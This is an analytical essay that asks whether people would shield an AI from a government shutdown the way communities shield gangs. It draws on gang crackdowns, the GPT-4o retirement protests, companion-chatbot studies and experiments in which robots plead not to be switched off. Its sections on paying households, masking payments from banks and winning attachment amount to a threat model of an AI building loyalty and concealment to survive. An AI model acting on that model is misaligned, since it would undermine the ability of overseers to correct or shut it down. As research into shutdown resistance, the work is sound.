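Most communities never learn how much they would risk to protect a gang. According to Lessing, police who enter gang areas rarely stay, and few governments challenge criminal governance for long. When a government does persist, the main questions are how long the community's protection delays it, who suffers as a result and whether the gang survives.

**Tivoli Gardens.** In August 2009, the United States asked Jamaica to extradite Christopher "Dudus" Coke on firearms and drug charges. Coke controlled Tivoli Gardens, a poor district of West Kingston. It was a "garrison", a neighbourhood that votes almost entirely for one party and is watched over by a local strongman. Its member of parliament was the prime minister, Bruce Golding. His government resisted the request for about nine months, objecting to how the Americans had obtained wiretap evidence,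 and gave in in May 2010.

Hundreds of residents then marched through Kingston in Coke's defence, many of them women dressed in white. One placard compared him to Jesus. Coke was known for giving out money and settling disputes, so some of the marchers were probably sincere, but people who lived under his gunmen also had reason to fear being absent.

The government declared a state of emergency on 23 May, and soldiers and police moved in the next day. According to Amnesty International, 74 people were killed within two days and at least 54 were injured, 28 of them members of the security forces. Over the two months of emergency rule, the authorities detained more than 4,000 people, most of them without charge. Jamaica's Public Defender gave a slightly higher death toll of 74 civilians and one soldier (Jamaica Gleaner, 2016).

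The operation missed Coke. Police caught him about a month later at a roadblock outside the district, and on 24 June Jamaica sent him to the United States, where he received a 23-year sentence (Global Voices, 2017). The unrest cost the economy an estimated US$258.8 million, or 2.1% of Jamaica's 2009 GDP, according to a brief by the think tank CaPRI (2016).

A commission of enquiry heard 94 witnesses over 90 days (Jamaica Gleaner, 2016). It called the army's decision to fire 37 mortar rounds into the district "reckless and wholly disproportionate". It recommended compensation for residents and an apology in Parliament (Stabroek News, 2016), but a later police review cleared the officers involved.

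Coke's connections and supporters delayed his extradition by about ten months but didn't prevent it. Politicians, rather than neighbours who hid him, were responsible for nine of those months. Residents suffered much of the harm when the delay ended. But a government that foresaw such harm might decide not to act at all, especially without a powerful ally pressing it to. Community protection may therefore work best before a raid, by making officials reluctant to order one.

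**El Salvador.** The Salvadoran crackdown was far larger, but the gangs it targeted, MS-13 and the two factions of Barrio 18, had made little effort to be liked. They lived mainly off extortion. In *Gang Rule*, Blattman and colleagues cite research finding that Salvadoran gangs provided little or no order or dispute resolution and did not try to earn residents' loyalty. They suggest this was because the gangs had almost no local drug trade to protect. The gangs did have influence over politicians. As Lessing notes, truces that reduced the violence had put them at the centre of national politics.

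In late March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of exception, which suspended several constitutional rights, and renewed it every month. By late 2024, President Nayib Bukele's government had detained more than 80,000 people, over 1% of the population. The official homicide rate fell from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024. The rate had been falling since 2015, and the official count excludes suspected gang members killed by the police, but residents of many neighbourhoods could again cross former gang borders.

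Bukele's high approval in opinion polls is hard to interpret, because people who could go to prison on an anonymous caller's word may be as careful with an interviewer as people living under a gang. But he also won re-election in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote, and fear alone is unlikely to explain such a result in a secret ballot.

The government broke the gangs' hold by jailing nearly everyone who could punish an informer, but it also jailed many innocent people. Bukele himself said in late 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 of them. Human rights organizations have documented torture, hundreds of deaths in custody and arrests on very thin evidence.

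In El Salvador, people who had stayed silent out of fear of the gangs began to talk within months, once the state had locked up the gang members and kept them there. It is much less clear that voters would have supported similar measures against a group that settled their disputes and kept burglars away. The case shows that a state can overcome a feared gang by severely curtailing civil liberties, but it offers little evidence about groups that people protect out of gratitude.

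**Matteo Messina Denaro.** Protection lasted much longer in Sicily. Messina Denaro, a Cosa Nostra boss from the western town of Castelvetrano, went into hiding in June 1993. Italian courts convicted him in his absence for his part in the 1992 murders of the anti-mafia magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino and in 1993 bombings on the mainland that killed ten people. Over the following decades, police arrested many of his relatives and associates and seized businesses linked to him, but did not find him.

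Carabinieri finally arrested the Mafia boss Matteo Messina Denaro on 16 January 2023 outside a private clinic in Palermo, where he was being treated for cancer. He had registered as Andrea Bonafede, a real man who had lent him his identity, and had been living in Campobello di Mazara, a few kilometres from his home town. Investigators had learned of his illness partly from notes hidden in his sister's house, and they searched for patients who matched it. He died in custody that September.

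He may not have needed an entire town to keep his secret. The police had few photographs of him, all decades old, so a shopkeeper might have served him for years without knowing who he was. Courts have since convicted relatives, a doctor and other helpers. A small circle could supply a name, a house and a car, and its members had family ties or a stake in his survival that most neighbours lacked. But they couldn't provide cancer treatment in private, and his need for it exposed him.

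His protection failed only partially, because it delayed his arrest by almost 30 years, most of his adult life. It harmed the people around him, several of whom went to prison. Coke's delay lasted only months, which suggests that a few committed helpers who keep quiet may protect a fugitive better than a crowd that demonstrates for him.

An organization can also outlast its leaders. In La Yogona, according to Moncada, federal police captured or killed several leaders of the Cartel de Tláhuac between 2017 and 2021. The leaders' children took over, and the group kept its territory.

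Famous cases like these are a poor guide to how often protection works. Messina Denaro is well known because he stayed free for so long, and Tivoli because so many people died there. A fugitive who is reported within a week soon drops out of the news. A gang may also be so well protected that no government ever moves against it, which leaves no crackdown to study. The Medellín studies largely avoid this problem because they compare places separated by a lottery or an old border. But they measured how much the combos governed and what residents thought of them, not whether anyone would hide a wanted man.

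## What could an AI offer people whom the state neglects?

Medellín's combos are useful to their neighbours partly because they are close by, respond quickly and take on problems that officials ignore. An AI system could be as fast and available at the same hours, but it can't be physically present. It would have to work over the internet or through humans who act for it, and it could provide income, companionship, judgments and expert advice in these ways.

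How much protection each of these might earn depends on how much people would lose if the system disappeared and on whom they thank for the help. Someone who credits the company behind a system may be content for the company to replace it with a different model.

### Income

AI agents have already advertised paid work to humans. RentAHuman, which Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on 1 February 2026, is a website where people list their skills and hourly rates so that agents can hire them for physical tasks (Built In, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*). Early offers ranged from $5 for photographs of odd things to $100 for holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it (The Decoder, *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*). The site paid in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. At least one person says he collected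 the $100, but the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, which reported the payment, had only his own screenshots as evidence.

The money comes from whoever funds the agent. On RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* page, the hirer sets a budget, and the site holds the payment until the hirer approves the work. No legal system recognizes an AI agent as a person (JURIST, *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready*, 2026), so the funds legally belong to somebody else. In an account published by the startup investor Y Combinator, RentAHuman's founders say their business includes collecting data for AI and robotics companies and helping to run an AI-managed laundromat.

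Much of the hiring doesn't seem to be by AI. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited the listings returned by searches of the site and a smaller rival on 31 May 2026. Of 779 genuine tasks, 676 had a label naming a human poster, and only 72, from 20 displayed names, had one naming an agent or bot. The labels are unreliable because users or platforms supply them, and an account labelled human may well be acting for an agent, or the reverse. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. The audit covered advertisements, so it can't show how many people earned anything.

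RentAHuman now claims more than 787,000 profiles. YeckehZaare's searches returned 981 listings of every kind, or about one for every 800 profiles, although the counts are months apart and the searches missed some listings. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered to work for $5 an hour, but no AI agents contacted him. He then applied for tasks, including one that paid 50 cents for each flyer he put up, and after two days he had earned nothing. According to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*, every task turned out to be advertising for an AI startup. Nobody could live on this income, and few people would hide an AI from the authorities to keep it.

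A regular job would create more dependence. In San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna manages Andon Market, a shop that sells books, candles and games. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and recruited the staff, who answer to it over Slack. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that after about four months the shop had three employees and was down $62,000.

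Andon Labs legally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, so they do not depend on Luna for their wages. The company says that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", though Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, notes that it added "For now." Humans were also involved in Luna's first dismissal of a worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and lost track of it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. They then reviewed its recommendation and carried out the firing themselves.

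Luna is generous. It approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced the shop to close. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance, Luna offered to send the money through a payment app on which it had no account. "She is probably the most lenient boss I have ever had," an employee told the New York Times.

Workers can like an easy boss without feeling indebted to it. In Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), another employee called the job the easiest he had ever had and described his supervisor as "a damn near non-entity". He worried more about the shop's failure to make money. Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026) reports that baristas at a café Andon Labs runs with another agent, Mona, put Mona's odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. These few workers are in publicized experiments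 and know that a company will pay them no matter what the agent does. An agent that really controlled the payroll might inspire more loyalty, or more fear of losing the job.

### What would it cost to pay 500 households?

An AI system that paid 500 households in a neighbourhood $100 a month each would spend $50,000 a month, or $600,000 a year. It would need a surplus of about $1,640 a day after paying for its own computing.

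A small shop like Andon Market is far from being able to support the 500 households. Luna estimated that the shop had to take in about $500 a day to break even, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Ukrainian site bzh.life. If half of every further dollar in sales were left after paying for the goods, and rent and wages stayed the same, the shop would need about $3,280 a day in sales beyond break-even to support the households. That would bring its total sales to about $3,800 a day, between seven and eight times the break-even figure. The shop actually lost about $500 a day over its first four months, though some of that may be setup costs.

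A shop in an expensive district is a poor way for an AI to earn money. An AI that sold programming or ran an online business would pay no rent and could run many copies of itself at once. It could also earn income from investments, but at a return of 5% a year it would need $12 million to produce $600,000 annually. Stealing would be faster, but it would give the police a reason to look for the AI.

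Single payments would attract little notice. For payments from 2026 onwards, a business in the United States must generally report what it pays a contractor once the total reaches $2,000 a year, up from $600, and each household would receive $1,200. But the scheme would make 6,000 payments a year, and 500 homes in one area receiving the same sum from the same source is an obvious pattern for a bank to question. The account also needs a human or a company as its holder, whose identity the bank has to check. Stablecoins would avoid the bank at first, but most of them move on public ledgers, so an investigator who identified one recipient could trace the payments back to the sender and then to the other 499. The firms that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze them.

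Some people who received money from an AI would have their own reasons to keep quiet about it. Supplemental Security Income, an American benefit for poor people who are old, blind or disabled, falls by one dollar for each dollar of unearned income above $20 a month. Someone on the benefit who declared a regular monthly gift of $100 would lose $80 in benefits. Someone who didn't declare it would already be hiding the payments from the government before anyone ordered a shutdown, and would risk trouble by reporting the sender.

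Cash also makes it hard for an AI to earn gratitude while staying hidden. If the 500 households know that the money comes from an AI, any of them can tell someone. If the AI pays through a charity or a shell company to hide its role, the charity or company gets the thanks. Combos face less of this problem because everyone on the block knows who they are, and the police often do too.

They also collect money from their neighbours, whereas the AI in this example would spend about $23 a week on each home. A system trying to win people over would do better to offer something that costs it little to produce. Assuming a personal assistant cost it $5 a month per household, serving the same 500 homes would cost $30,000 a year.

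### Companionship

An AI needs few resources to provide company, and millions of people already seek it from chatbots. In *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, the Pew Research Center (2026) reports on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults. One in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. That 4% is roughly ten million adults, though Pew asked whether they ever did this, so some may have tried it only once. Among adults under 30, the shares were 20% and 7% (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

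In the best-known trial of how such conversations affect people, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices seemed at first to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but these advantages shrank among heavy users.

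People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This doesn't prove that talking longer caused these problems, because the researchers didn't assign how long anyone talked, and lonely people may have talked more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether using one left people better or worse off than not using one.

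A later trial did include people who used no companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, or to play word games. The trial had 183 participants and lasted 21 days, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people. Four weeks after the trial, a follow-up found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika.

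A system probably couldn't make people attached just by giving everyone in a neighbourhood an artificial friend. Most people assigned one for three weeks seem able to stop using it. Those who become attached are more likely to be people who went looking for company, a minority that a short trial of ordinary volunteers may largely miss.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept relying on the characters for companionship had lower well-being at the second survey, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The evidence is observational, and almost two-thirds of the original group had dropped out, although the researchers adjusted for that. A quarter of the 439 (108 people) had given up chatbots altogether, so even people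 who chose the service themselves often leave without anyone taking it away.

People who keep using an AI companion may come to need it more. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews research suggesting that talking to a companion can relieve loneliness for a while, particularly when the user feels heard, but that people who continue for longer may withdraw from offline relationships and become lonelier again. These users would lose a great deal in a shutdown, perhaps including their only conversation of the day.

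She would also credit the companion itself, because it has a name and remembers what she told it last week, while she deals with the company mainly through its bills. No other good an AI could offer is as personal, although a company can sometimes recreate the same character on a different model.

But isolation also limits what a lonely user can do for the AI. A person with few friends has few people to recruit and may not know anyone who owns suitable hardware. Many voters might also think that a shutdown would help the users protesting against it. In a Pew survey from June 2026, 39% of American adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026).

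### Settling disputes

Combos outdo the state most clearly when someone refuses to pay a debt. An AI could hear both sides of such a dispute at any hour, read every message between them and propose a settlement within minutes. Some evidence suggests that people would accept its wording. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024 the "Habermas Machine", a language model that helped small groups of British people find common ground on political questions. Each member wrote an opinion. The model drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them and put forward the one it expected to be most widely acceptable. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms.

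Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. But they were strangers discussing public policy, and none had to pay money or give up land afterwards.

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, went further in November 2025 when it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system assesses the claims and evidence and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues as the award. It serves businesses that have contracts and invoices and have agreed to the process, rather than neighbours who have no access to a court.

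If the losing side of an arbitration refuses to pay, the winner can ask a court to confirm the award. A confirmed award has the force of a judgment, so officials can seize the loser's money or property to pay it. An AI arbitrator has no means of its own to enforce an award. If a government had ordered the system shut down, its courts would be unlikely to keep enforcing the system's decisions, so the service would lose much of its value when the system needed people to protect it.

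An AI could enforce some decisions without a court if it already held what the parties were fighting over. RentAHuman, for example, holds the payment while the worker does the job, so whoever controls that money can settle a dispute over pay by releasing or withholding it. An AI could do the same with deposits, or refuse to serve anyone who ignored its rulings. That would cover a quarrel over wages for a delivery, provided both sides had agreed beforehand to leave the money with the AI, but it would not remove a violent husband from a house. For that, the AI would need police, neighbours or a gang to act on its word, and the victim would probably be grateful to them rather than to the AI.

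An AI that arbitrates disputes will also disappoint someone in most cases, and that person will have a motive to report it. An AI companion can avoid this because it can please every user at once.

### Health and legal help

An AI's clearest advantage over a gang is in giving expert advice. In the February survey, 20% of American adults told Pew that they already used chatbots for medical advice, five times as many as used them for companionship. An AI could also offer legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received too little help or none for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

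*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a joint study by Penda Health and OpenAI, describes one of the largest tests of medical AI in ordinary practice. The test took place in Nairobi at 15 clinics belonging to Penda, which provides primary care at low prices. Some clinicians had AI Consult, and others did not. The tool used an OpenAI model to check the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it detected. The clinician made the final decision.

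The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that using it throughout Penda would prevent diagnostic errors in about 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. But about eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in a good result, and Penda had worked to persuade its clinicians to use the tool.

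A patient whose clinician avoided a mistake because of a red signal would probably never learn about the signal. She would thank the clinician, or Penda. If a regulator ordered the model shut down, she would have no reason to defend it, and Penda could look for another model to produce the same three-colour signals.

The clinicians do know what the tool does for them, and all who answered a survey said it improved the care they gave. This could make the clinic a more useful protector than its patients. A clinic has records, lawyers and a public reputation, and it could tell officials roughly how many more errors to expect if they switched the model off before a substitute was ready. Those officials would then face a problem like the one facing a São Paulo official who wants to break the PCC but worries about the murder rate.

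People who ask a chatbot directly at least know where the answer came from. But most need help with a problem such as a rash or a landlord's letter only occasionally, and have little reason to think about the system in between. People with a chronic illness or a long benefits case would depend on it more, especially if it held years of their history.

### Which good creates the strongest tie?

The ranking below is based on both how much people would lose and how attached they would be to one particular system. It is a judgment from the evidence above, since nobody has compared the four directly.

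| Rank | Good | What a shutdown would cost people | Whom they would credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Companionship | A great deal, for a small minority | The companion itself |
| 2 | Income | A great deal, if it pays the rent | Usually the employer or owner |
| 3 | Health and legal help | Much where professionals are scarce, otherwise little | The clinic, or the chatbot's brand |
| 4 | Dispute resolution | Little, except during a dispute | Whoever enforces the decision |

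Companionship comes first because its users value the particular character they talk to. Income could easily rank above it on need alone, since more people would risk something for their rent than for a conversation. But a dollar from another source is just as good, and no AI yet seems to pay a community's rent with money it controls. Dispute resolution comes last, even though it is central to criminal governance, because a combo's rulings depend on the young men who can enforce them.

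The ranking would change for an AI that needed people to keep quiet about it more than it needed them to love it. People with undeclared payments to hide have a practical reason not to talk to the authorities, while devoted users of an AI companion are more likely to complain loudly when it is shut down.

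## Have people already fought to keep an AI running?

Customers have protested several times when a company withdrew or altered an AI system they were fond of. The best-documented case concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It could hold a spoken conversation and laugh at a joke, and many users came to prefer its warm, chatty manner to that of later models. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days.

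OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as a product decision. No authority had ordered it to, and the company did not accuse the model of pursuing a hidden aim. The case can therefore show what people will do on behalf of a model and whether the developer gives in, but not how many of them would have continued if they had learned that the model was dangerous.

### Removed, restored and removed again

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users without warning. In a Reddit question-and-answer session with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, many users complained that the new model was dumber and asked for the old one back. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, Altman soon agreed to let subscribers to the paid Plus plan choose GPT-4o again. The model was back within days, but Altman said OpenAI would watch how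 much subscribers used it before deciding how long to keep its older models.

The company's own account suggests that the complaints caused this reversal. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it had acted on "clear feedback" from some paying users, who wanted more time to move their work to another model and liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The reversal was also easy, because OpenAI still ran the model for software developers and only had to put it back on ChatGPT's menu.

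In late September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Some users started a new petition against what they saw as one model being passed off as another. OpenAI called the switching a safety measure and kept it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now had more personality and more settings for warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI did not reverse its decision despite a Change.org petition to keep the model. The petition had nearly 21,000 signatures just after the retirement, according to TechRadar's *« On l’a perdu »*. By 11 October it had 23,930.

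The campaign disputes the 0.1% figure because most ChatGPT users were on the free plan and couldn't select GPT-4o. It puts the total number of ChatGPT users at about 800 million. If OpenAI used a similar total, 0.1% would be 800,000 people a day, or about 38 for every signature on the petition in February. The share of users who signed could be even lower, because some signatories may not have been users.

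OpenAI may have found the second protest easier to resist because it had given two weeks' notice and most people had already moved to newer models. In August, by contrast, it had removed a model people were using by default. A protest seems more likely to work when it begins before users have had time to adjust, although two episodes at one company are little evidence for a general rule.

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, developers could still pay to use some versions of it through the company's programming interface. OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the version that many fans liked best, a few days later. One long-standing campaigner was still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o in October.

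Some users tried to pressure OpenAI financially. They posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions, and the campaign called for a "Global Cancellation Strike" on 13 February. Fans in China threatened to cancel and wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. Nobody has published a reliable count of the cancellations.

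On 28 February, just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with placards and several hundred paper cranes. One participant wrote afterwards that they had made their demands and left with nothing. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for less. It wanted OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to 量子位. A separate petition for the weights, begun in February, had 472 signatures.

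### What did the protesters want?

Two studies have analysed X posts with the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) draws on 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, a period that covers the first removal and the restoration. Two researchers read every post and marked whether it fitted any of ten categories.

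About 27% of the posts showed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% showed practical dependence on it. Both figures include the 6% that showed both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a "huge blow". Others had named their companion and did not believe it could survive on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the ten categories.

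Lai also tested whether people who felt they had lost a choice protested differently. Software searched each post for phrases about losing a choice, demands about rights and consent, and expressions of grief or betrayal. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also contained demands about rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief or betrayal were only slightly more common in posts about losing a choice, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

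The link with rights comes largely from the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Of these, 16 (51.6%) included demands about rights. The share was 14.6% in the 41 posts that mentioned a loss of choice more mildly, about the same as in posts that barely mentioned choice or didn't mention it at all. People who write that OpenAI "forced" a model on them may also be the kind of people who write about rights, so Lai treats the result as an association and the jump among the 31 posts as only suggestive.

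If the association is causal, a developer could reduce resistance to a shutdown by giving users some choice about what replaces the system. That would calm people who object to how the company treated them, but it might not help someone mourning Rui.

Wu, an independent researcher, studied a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026. The collection has 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Posting was heaviest around the retirement in February. Accounts averaged almost ten posts each, so the number of posts makes it look as if more people took part than did.

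A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts using categories that Wu had written. It found that 27,560 posts made a specific demand or claim. The table lists the main demands and claims, and a post could count in more than one row.

| What the post called for | Share of posts with a claim |
|---|---|
| OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Access to GPT-4o, restored or continued | 42.1% |
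| An end to changes in the model's behaviour, including switching | 20.8% |
| More control for users over which model they use | 19.8% |
| An end to the stigma attached to its users | 12.9% |
| Fair notice and adequate replacements | 11.6% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 3.5% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

The 3.5% (976 posts) is the most relevant figure for whether users might host a model, because it includes calls for open weights and for copies that people could run themselves. But in some of these posts, users only asked OpenAI to keep an archive. Most campaigners wanted OpenAI to keep providing GPT-4o. Wu's data end six weeks after the retirement, so interest in the weights may have grown since.

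Only 2.3% of the posts that were clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 28% said that nothing else was as good. Its users found it hard to replace, even though OpenAI offered them newer models in the same app.

Both samples include only people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, so neither can show what ordinary GPT-4o users thought. Some may also have exaggerated their grief or anger for an audience. Lai's sample covers nine days and one language.

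The checks on the language model's sorting in Wu's study are also unfinished. Five models and one person re-sorted a sample of 200 posts, but only by the reasons people gave. Agreement ranged from 0.61 to 0.72 for the six main reasons, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody has yet run the same checks on the claims, so the 42% and the 3.5% are provisional.

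How posts are sorted can greatly change the counts. In an earlier case file, published in May, #Keep4o Community (2026) reported on exactly 61,846 posts from the same eight months, apparently the same collection. It counted 2,551 posts saying that other models were no substitute, while Wu counted 6,448. The order of the largest categories may be more reliable than any single percentage.

### The campaign's appeals to officials

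When OpenAI would not give way, the campaign turned to governments. In the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), issued three days before the retirement, campaigners called on the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers. They also demanded an apology, renewed access and the release of text-only weights.

In its press release, the campaign alleges that Altman promised in August to give "plenty" of notice before any future retirement, and that he said in October there were no plans to retire GPT-4o. The campaign claims OpenAI gave such assurances to keep people subscribed over the holidays while already planning to remove the model. The short notice is documented, but the campaign offers no direct evidence of what OpenAI was planning in October.

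The campaign also ran a survey, which it says it prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware. The case file reports 645 respondents. Of those with a medical condition or disability who had tried an alternative, 95% said other models could not replace GPT-4o. The campaign uses terms from American disability law to argue that the removal therefore harmed disabled people disproportionately. The campaign collected these figures itself, and the people who missed the model most had the most reason to answer.

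Some of the press release's other claims go beyond their sources. For example, it cites Lai's work as proof of a "neurological" bereavement, but Lai studied the wording of posts and took no brain measurements.

The officials the campaign hoped to persuade already had other worries about chatbots. In September 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI, told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers, according to Colorado Politics' *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025). That December, dozens of other state and territorial attorneys general warned AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, as Gizmodo reported.

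The case file says that OpenAI never replied to the survey, and it mentions no action by either justice department. Its main proposal, which would require little of officials, is to give paying users GPT-4o back for an extra fee, with a daily usage limit.

### Did Fable 5's users respond in the same way?

In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 three days after the model went on sale. The order makes this case closer to enforcement than GPT-4o's retirement was, although Fable 5 was not misaligned either. The public responded quickly but talked mainly about work and security.

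The open letter from security professionals went to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Turner's *Cyber Leaders Warn Anthropic Ban Could Weaken Defenders*, the letter argued that the restrictions would take a tool away from defenders while their adversaries kept advancing. AI Village, one of the groups that helped to draft it, accepted in *On Fable and Export Controls* that states have a right to regulate their companies, but wanted a more transparent process.

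*Restore public access to Claude Fable 5*, a Change.org petition open to ordinary users, asked the government to withdraw the order. A letter from researchers and other citizens in Australia, *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026), asked their prime minister to seek an exemption for American allies. It was dated the day after the order.

Other customers wanted their money back, and many of them had upgraded their accounts just to try the model. VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, a Vietnamese report, says Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had paid between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the European Union had more success than Americans, because EU law gives them 14 days to cancel a digital service.

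The US lifted its export controls on Fable 5 only after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The model then came back with a stricter filter and a temporary cap on use. International Business Times UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* quotes a complaint from a group that tests coding models: "This is not the model that got banned." GPT-4o's users had objected to model switching for much the same reason.

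People had only three days to get attached to Fable 5, and many used it for programming. They also had reason to expect it back, since Anthropic was publicly contesting the order, whereas OpenAI had decided to retire GPT-4o. The difference in tone may reflect how long people had used each model and what they used it for, more than who switched it off.

### Earlier losses: Replika and Soulmate

Users of the companion app Replika had been through something similar in February 2023, when the company stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Lai describes research in which users compared the change to their companion's death, even though the app still worked and the companion kept its name. They felt betrayed and saw the update as a moral wrong by the company.

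Replika's maker, Luka, partly gave in to the complaints in March by restoring the earlier version for people who had signed up before February. The complaints did not sway Italy's data protection authority. It had ordered Luka in February to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors, and it fined the company 5 million euros in 2025.

Soulmate, a smaller companion app, shut down in 2023. Jaime Banks of Syracuse University studied its users' reactions in *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024). Their responses depended partly on what they thought their companion was. Users who saw it as a set of ideas or data could try to "reincarnate" it by recreating its character on another service, while those who thought it belonged to that one app were more likely to grieve for it as dead.

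An AI companion could earn less protection from users who believe it can move to another service, because they have less reason to fight for a particular model and may open an account elsewhere. Lai found few such moves among GPT-4o's users, who mostly saw the companion as inseparable from the model. They had no alternative they would accept, so they put pressure on OpenAI.

### Will people switch off a robot that objects?

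None of these users could stop the shutdown, because the company controlled the switch. Two laboratory experiments gave participants control of the switch.

Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published the first of these studies, *"Daisy, Daisy, give me your answer do!"*, in 2007. Participants played a guessing game with the iCat, a tabletop robot with a cat's face that could talk and move its features. It gave some people clever advice and others poor advice, and its manner was either agreeable or not. The experimenter then asked them to turn it off with a dial. The iCat begged them not to, and its speech slowed as they turned the dial. People who had played with the clever, agreeable robot hesitated about three times as long as those who had played with the dim, disagreeable one.

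Aike Horstmann and colleagues gave people more freedom to refuse in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting humans from switching the robot off?* (2018). Participants did tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot that was either chatty or businesslike. The experimenter then said they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 of the participants, the robot pleaded to stay on and said it was afraid of the dark.

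Of the 43 people whose robot objected to being switched off, 13 (30%) left it on. The other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people whose robot had not objected. Some of those who refused felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, while others were afraid of doing something wrong. People hesitated longest when the objection followed a businesslike conversation, perhaps because an emotional plea was more surprising from a robot that had shown no feelings before.

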